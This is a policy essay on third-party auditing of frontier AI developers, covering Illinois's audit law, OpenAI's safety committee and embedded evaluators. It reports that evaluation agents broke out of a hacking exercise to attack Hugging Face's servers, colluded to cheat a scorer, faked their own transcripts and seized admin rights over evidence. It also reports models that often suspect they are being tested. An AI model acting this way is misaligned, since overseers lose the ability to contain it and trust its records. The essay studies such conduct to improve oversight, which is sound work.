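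The trade groups are probably right about the state of the auditing profession, but that is an odd reason to oppose a law that would begin to set its rules. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took their letter as evidence that the state needed a framework for deciding who may conduct audits and how. The groups' concern is a better argument against making audits compulsory too soon. Illinois has given auditors about 18 months to prepare, and guaranteed demand for audits should attract more auditors.

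But that market will be small. If a dozen developers each need one audit a year, a specialist firm might get most of its income from one or two of them and could hardly afford to lose them. General accounting firms would depend less on any single client but have less technical expertise. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies now choose their own. As in the Gujarat experiment, companies would no longer pay their auditors directly.

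Some people who call for stricter rules also have a commercial interest in them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors and sees a "giant loophole" in a White House agreement on AI. Schellman provides accredited AI assessments, so it would gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms. The question is still a good one, and Illinois has not answered it.

### How much assurance an Illinois audit would give

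In their 2026 proposal for frontier AI auditing, Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers can tell a brief review from a thorough one. The lowest level is a time-limited audit of a particular system. The highest is continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. They think the highest levels need further technical work before anyone can apply them, and they warn that audits could become a box-ticking exercise if standards are poor or fall behind the technology.

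An audit that met only the Illinois minimum would be near the bottom of this scale. It takes place once a year, although a developer may release several models in that time. The auditor reads documents that the company supplies, and the Act does not mention access to the models or interviews with staff. The Act also does not require the auditor to look for deception, so a developer that kept two versions of its test results could show the auditor the better one.

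The audit is also narrower than the kind Brundage and colleagues propose. They want auditors to verify a company's safety and security claims and to measure its systems and practices against outside standards. Illinois requires only part of that verification. An auditor could do much more with the developer's consent. The report has to describe the method and the information reviewed, so careful readers will be able to tell a thorough audit from a minimal one. It would help if auditors had to state an assurance level on the first page.

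The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) sets out conditions for effective assessment and warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public.

Illinois's law does fairly well on the causes of risk. Frameworks must cover the theft of models and the possibility that a model used inside the company will get around oversight, both of which a test of the finished product could easily miss. The law does badly on the harms that affect most people, because the audit covers only catastrophes. The law is mixed on the third point. A favourable audit gives the developer no legal immunity, but the company controls the redactions and could advertise the result to customers who don't realise that nobody had to test the model.

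Requiring more testing would not be a simple remedy. The same organisation's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that tests that reliably measure what assessors intend are very hard to design, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. Illinois lawmakers therefore had some reason to start with procedures, which an auditor can check against documents. But Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the explainer, also wants audits that can change how companies behave, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). To that end, the simplest improvement to the Illinois law would be to require developers to answer each recommendation publicly.

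### Proposals elsewhere

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a more ambitious federal proposal, a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs and could suspend them or revoke their licences. Large developers would have to hire an IVO twice a year and give it timely access to unredacted materials, records and staff.

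The draft would correct several weaknesses of the Illinois law. The IVO would assess whether the developer's framework was adequate as well as whether the developer had followed it, so a developer could no longer pass easily by weakening its promises. The federal center would receive the results and could refer violations to the attorney general. It would also supervise the auditors, somewhat as the PCAOB does for accountants. Developers would still choose which licensed IVO to hire.

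The FRONTIER Act, which Germer criticised, is another federal proposal. Virginia has taken a smaller step with a new law, SB 384, which directs state officials to study whether a system of IVOs would be feasible and what effects it would have.

| Measure | Main provision | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly outside audit of large frontier developers | Law. Audits begin in 2028. |
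| California SB 813 | State designation of IVOs | Law. Criteria are due by 1 January 2028. |
| California AB 1405 | Registration and conduct rules for AI auditors | Law. The registry is due by 1 January 2029. |
| Virginia SB 384 | Study of an IVO system | Law, but it requires only the study. |
| Great American AI Act | Federal licensing of IVOs, which large developers must hire twice a year | Discussion draft |
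| FRONTIER Act | Federal rules for advanced AI | Proposal |
| New California bill | Auditors inside AI companies | Proposal, reported in December 2026 |

The new California bill would have auditors work inside the company, where they could watch how it decides to release a model and ask questions before the release. An auditor who visits once a year sees the records the company has kept. But auditors who spend every day with the company's staff may grow reluctant to criticise them. The legislature's next session does not begin until 7 December 2026, so lawmakers have yet to debate the bill.

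## Oversight bodies inside AI companies and the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face

Illinois audits do not begin until 2028, but some AI companies already have oversight arrangements. OpenAI has a board committee that can delay the release of a model, and since autumn 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to let outside evaluators work on their premises. After the committee was formed but before those agreements, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and three outside investigators spent six days reading what the agents had written.

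### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the closest equivalent at an AI company to a listed company's audit committee. It began in May 2024 as an advisory group that included the chief executive, Sam Altman, according to OpenAI (2024). That September, OpenAI replaced it with a committee that could supervise safety evaluations and delay launches. Fortune (2024) names four members: Zico Kolter, the chair, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

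The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for a set of commitments. Fortune (2025) describes the central one as a promise to put safety and security before financial considerations. The main commitments on oversight are these:

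- The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the corporation. It can require safety measures, including a halt to a model's release.
- When the corporation's directors decide safety and security matters, they may consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' profits.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the corporation's board, but may observe its meetings. UNB reports that Kolter also has access to all safety-related information.
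- The corporation must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs.
- Within a year, at least two directors, including the committee's chair, must sit only on the nonprofit's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that the attorney general will get advance notice of significant changes in governance.

Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by two advocacy groups that regard the restructuring as a loss for the public, accepts this testimony as evidence that OpenAI is honouring the commitment. But outsiders don't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or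 why, so they can't tell whether it has stopped anything dangerous.

### Independence, information and resources

Kolter looks fairly independent, since he has no seat on the corporation's board. But when Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's commitments in September 2026, every other director of the nonprofit also sat on the corporation's board. OpenAI had until late October to name a second nonprofit director without a seat on the corporation's board, and had not yet done so. The two directors it added in July joined both boards, and both run companies that OpenAI presents on its website as customers. The agreements let the board decide whether such a business tie compromises a director's independence, whereas the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars audit committee members from taking consulting fees.

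Kolter has a broad formal right to information. Enron's directors also had broad rights, but they never heard about their auditor's doubts. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the security failures that preceded the Hugging Face break-in.

The committee seems weakest on resources. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the corporation. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The committee may borrow OpenAI's safety staff, but it would then depend on the people whose work it is supposed to check.

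The committee's legal footing is also hard to assess because its right to approve or block the corporation's actions is contractual, and OpenAI has not published the contract. Not For Private Gain noted in an earlier update that the attorneys general define "safety and security issues" to include everything the committee's members do and decide. This definition protects the committee's decisions on matters it takes up, but doesn't settle which matters OpenAI must bring to it.

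### The break-in and the records OpenAI already had

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills on a set of exercises called ExploitGym when some of the agents left the exercise and attacked Hugging Face's servers. According to Not For Private Gain, the agents copied private code and internal credentials. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents were responsible, by which time Hugging Face had announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement.

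OpenAI had earlier warnings. In May, a team noticed that agents working on separate tasks were leaving each other messages, but did not understand the significance. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal server. When OpenAI rebuilt the server, it wiped the messages stored there, which destroyed some of the evidence. It resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The software that normally monitors agents' written reasoning was not running on them.

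This resembles the morning at Knight Capital when emails went unread, except that some people at OpenAI did see the signs and misjudged them. A log would have helped only if someone reading it had the authority to stop the evaluation and was independent enough of it to want to.

### What METR's investigators received

On 29 July, eight days after disclosing its role, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another research group, did the work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the findings and the terms of the investigation.

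OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they concealed it, how they worked together, and whether the exercises themselves had contributed. The agreement left out the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the adequacy of its planned fixes. The day before, METR had published its own list of questions for such investigations, which The Decoder reports included whether particular training had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR acknowledged that a full investigation might take weeks or months.

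The investigators worked from a copy of the agents' main message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not question the model behind about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it.

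OpenAI provided all of this in stages. On the first visit, which was meant to be the only one, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. METR says it significantly revised its report as a result. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but if it had refused, the investigators could only have recorded the refusal.

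### What they could and couldn't establish

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they worked together to find a way to cheat the automated scorer. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

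The investigators also checked whether their records were complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that they had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95 percent of the board's activity, though parts of many transcripts were missing. Zhao's method for auditing an agent's emails relies on the same kind of comparison between two records.

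The integrity of the records was harder to confirm. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contain faked entries. The fakes METR found were all small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones or changes to the message board. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. Company logs are usually at risk from employees with something to hide, but here the agents under investigation could also reach some of the evidence.

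The volume of text was another problem. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. One million tokens is very roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading, so three people could have read only a tiny part of the material in six days. They gave most of the analysis to AI assistants running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 percent or so of the agents in the incident. The assistants produced more than a thousand pages, made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case an assistant failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. METR found no sign that the assistants had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

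The findings about the agents' numbers and communication are therefore stronger than those about their motives. Anyone with the same records could count the agents again. The account of why they acted rests on a small selection of their written reasoning, which is imperfect evidence even when a person selects it.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's private report contained more than a hundred quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty of them in the published version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR was allowed to say whether the redactions mattered, and it said they did not affect its conclusions except where noted. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI.

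METR admits in a footnote to its report that it was aware a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions, but even an investigator that charges no fee can have a reason to be lenient if it needs the company's permission to return.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, claiming that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). No court has yet ruled on that claim. OpenAI had already called the incident a "warning shot", and in August it announced new safeguards, a revision of its safety framework and steps to slow its training in the meantime.

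Whether the attack was foreseeable depends largely on what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June, and METR's investigation mostly did not cover those months. The lawsuit could bring out records from that period, because a court can order a company to produce them, but this could take a long time, as the plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case found.

### The evaluators who moved in

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Sam Altman soon promised the same at OpenAI. The two companies have kept these promises to different degrees.

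Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work. The team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

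These terms are better than METR's earlier ones. The participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an agreement that let Anthropic block publication altogether, though Anthropic did not block the review or remove anything from it.

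Two METR reviews from November show what closer access can produce. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought that the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Such a public disagreement is a good sign of independence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers were told that this evidence was missing, but could not check METR's conclusions against it. For both reviews, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it announced in October, which covers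 only narrow categories. It is unclear when the narrower terms take effect.

OpenAI's arrangement is more fragmented. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on the day California sued, names four organisations, and each has its own subject:

- Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, is examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside the company for four months.
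- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks that this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

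Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full report, including those results, goes to the Safety and Security Committee, which also hears disputes about access and redactions. This is a sensible use of the committee, but a few part-time directors with no known staff will have to judge technical findings that nobody else outside the company can read.

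Apollo cannot publish anything based on its conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI has some reason for this rule, since one employee's remark may be wrong. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would deter most people with something awkward to report. OpenAI told NPR that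 assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models, safety practices and risk management | A separate, agreed subject for each assessor |
| Duration | "Ongoing", according to Amodei's pledge | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
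| Redaction | Narrow categories under the October terms. METR may criticise redactions. | Confidential information. Apollo and Transluce may explain how redactions affect their conclusions. |
| Delay | Anthropic has given up its veto over publication. | OpenAI may ask for a delay. |
| Ending | Anthropic can withdraw the access it granted. | Pilots lapse unless OpenAI agrees to continue. |

A delay in publishing assessors' findings can be reasonable. In its principles for assessors, OpenAI asks for time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers commonly give software companies the same time. The delay should have a fixed limit, or the company could keep a finding quiet until the model is obsolete.

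The last row matters most to Gyges (2026), who argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. The main objection is that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, but those terms do not meet this objection. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that rules for accountants would treat such ties as a conflict of interest. Money is less of a concern, because METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months and does not depend on fees from the companies it assesses. Transluce also takes no payment from OpenAI, apart from computing and office facilities.

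### Models that recognise tests

Auditors have a particular reason to want access to internal records because advanced models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported the results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

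A model that considers this possibility may not behave differently because of it, but if it does, a good result shows only how the model acts when it thinks someone is checking. The engineers in Gujarat dealt with the same problem by measuring factories' pollution without warning, but it is much harder to surprise a model that suspects a test nearly every time.

Records of real use let an auditor see, without staging a test, what a model did during ordinary work, when there were fewer signs that it was being examined. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two further reasons for looking beyond tests of finished models. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model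 could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development.

The agents in that incident knew they were being scored and misbehaved anyway, so tests are still useful. But the investigators could not have learned anything about the message board from a score alone. They needed the full record of what the agents had done to get their scores.

Of OpenAI's four assessors, Apollo is the most clearly assigned to examine real use, since one of its questions is whether models have attempted subversion during OpenAI's internal work. Starting with internal use also avoids exposing customers' conversations, which caused much trouble in the ChatGPT copyright case. But a company's engineers may use its models quite differently from everyone else.

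### Voluntary access or a legal right

Voluntary access has been fast. METR's team was at OpenAI's offices on the day the two reached an agreement, and it published its report four weeks later. No American law gave outside evaluators a right to those transcripts, and Illinois's audits would not have covered them in time. Cooperation also improved the report, because OpenAI's researchers explained how they had put the data together and looked for more when asked. Employees answering a legal demand, with lawyers present, might have volunteered less.

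The drawback is that the company decides what the investigation covers. OpenAI's terms allowed a detailed account of the agents' actions but excluded most of what its managers did. A company can also decline to invite investigators after its worst incident, or to renew a pilot after a critical report, much as X replaced the auditor that had criticised it. Competition may discourage this while the leading companies are trying to look responsible, but that pressure could disappear after a change of management or a bad financial year.

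A legal right to investigate would also make evaluators freer to write what they think. METR softened some of what it wrote because it wanted companies to keep inviting investigators. It would have had little reason to do so if companies had to let investigators in. Air accident investigators in the United States do not need an airline's permission, so they can criticize the airline without risking their access.

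Legally required and voluntary access can coexist, since a law that guarantees a minimum does not stop a company from offering more. The voluntary agreements have also made such a law easier to draft. Companies have already agreed to let evaluators disclose that evidence is missing and to send an unredacted report to an overseer, so they can hardly call either requirement unworkable. It is harder to find an overseer that the company does not control and that has the staff to read the report. The 2025 agreements are a start. According to Not For Private Gain, they entitle the attorney general to hire experts at the OpenAI nonprofit's expense, though they do not bind any other AI company.
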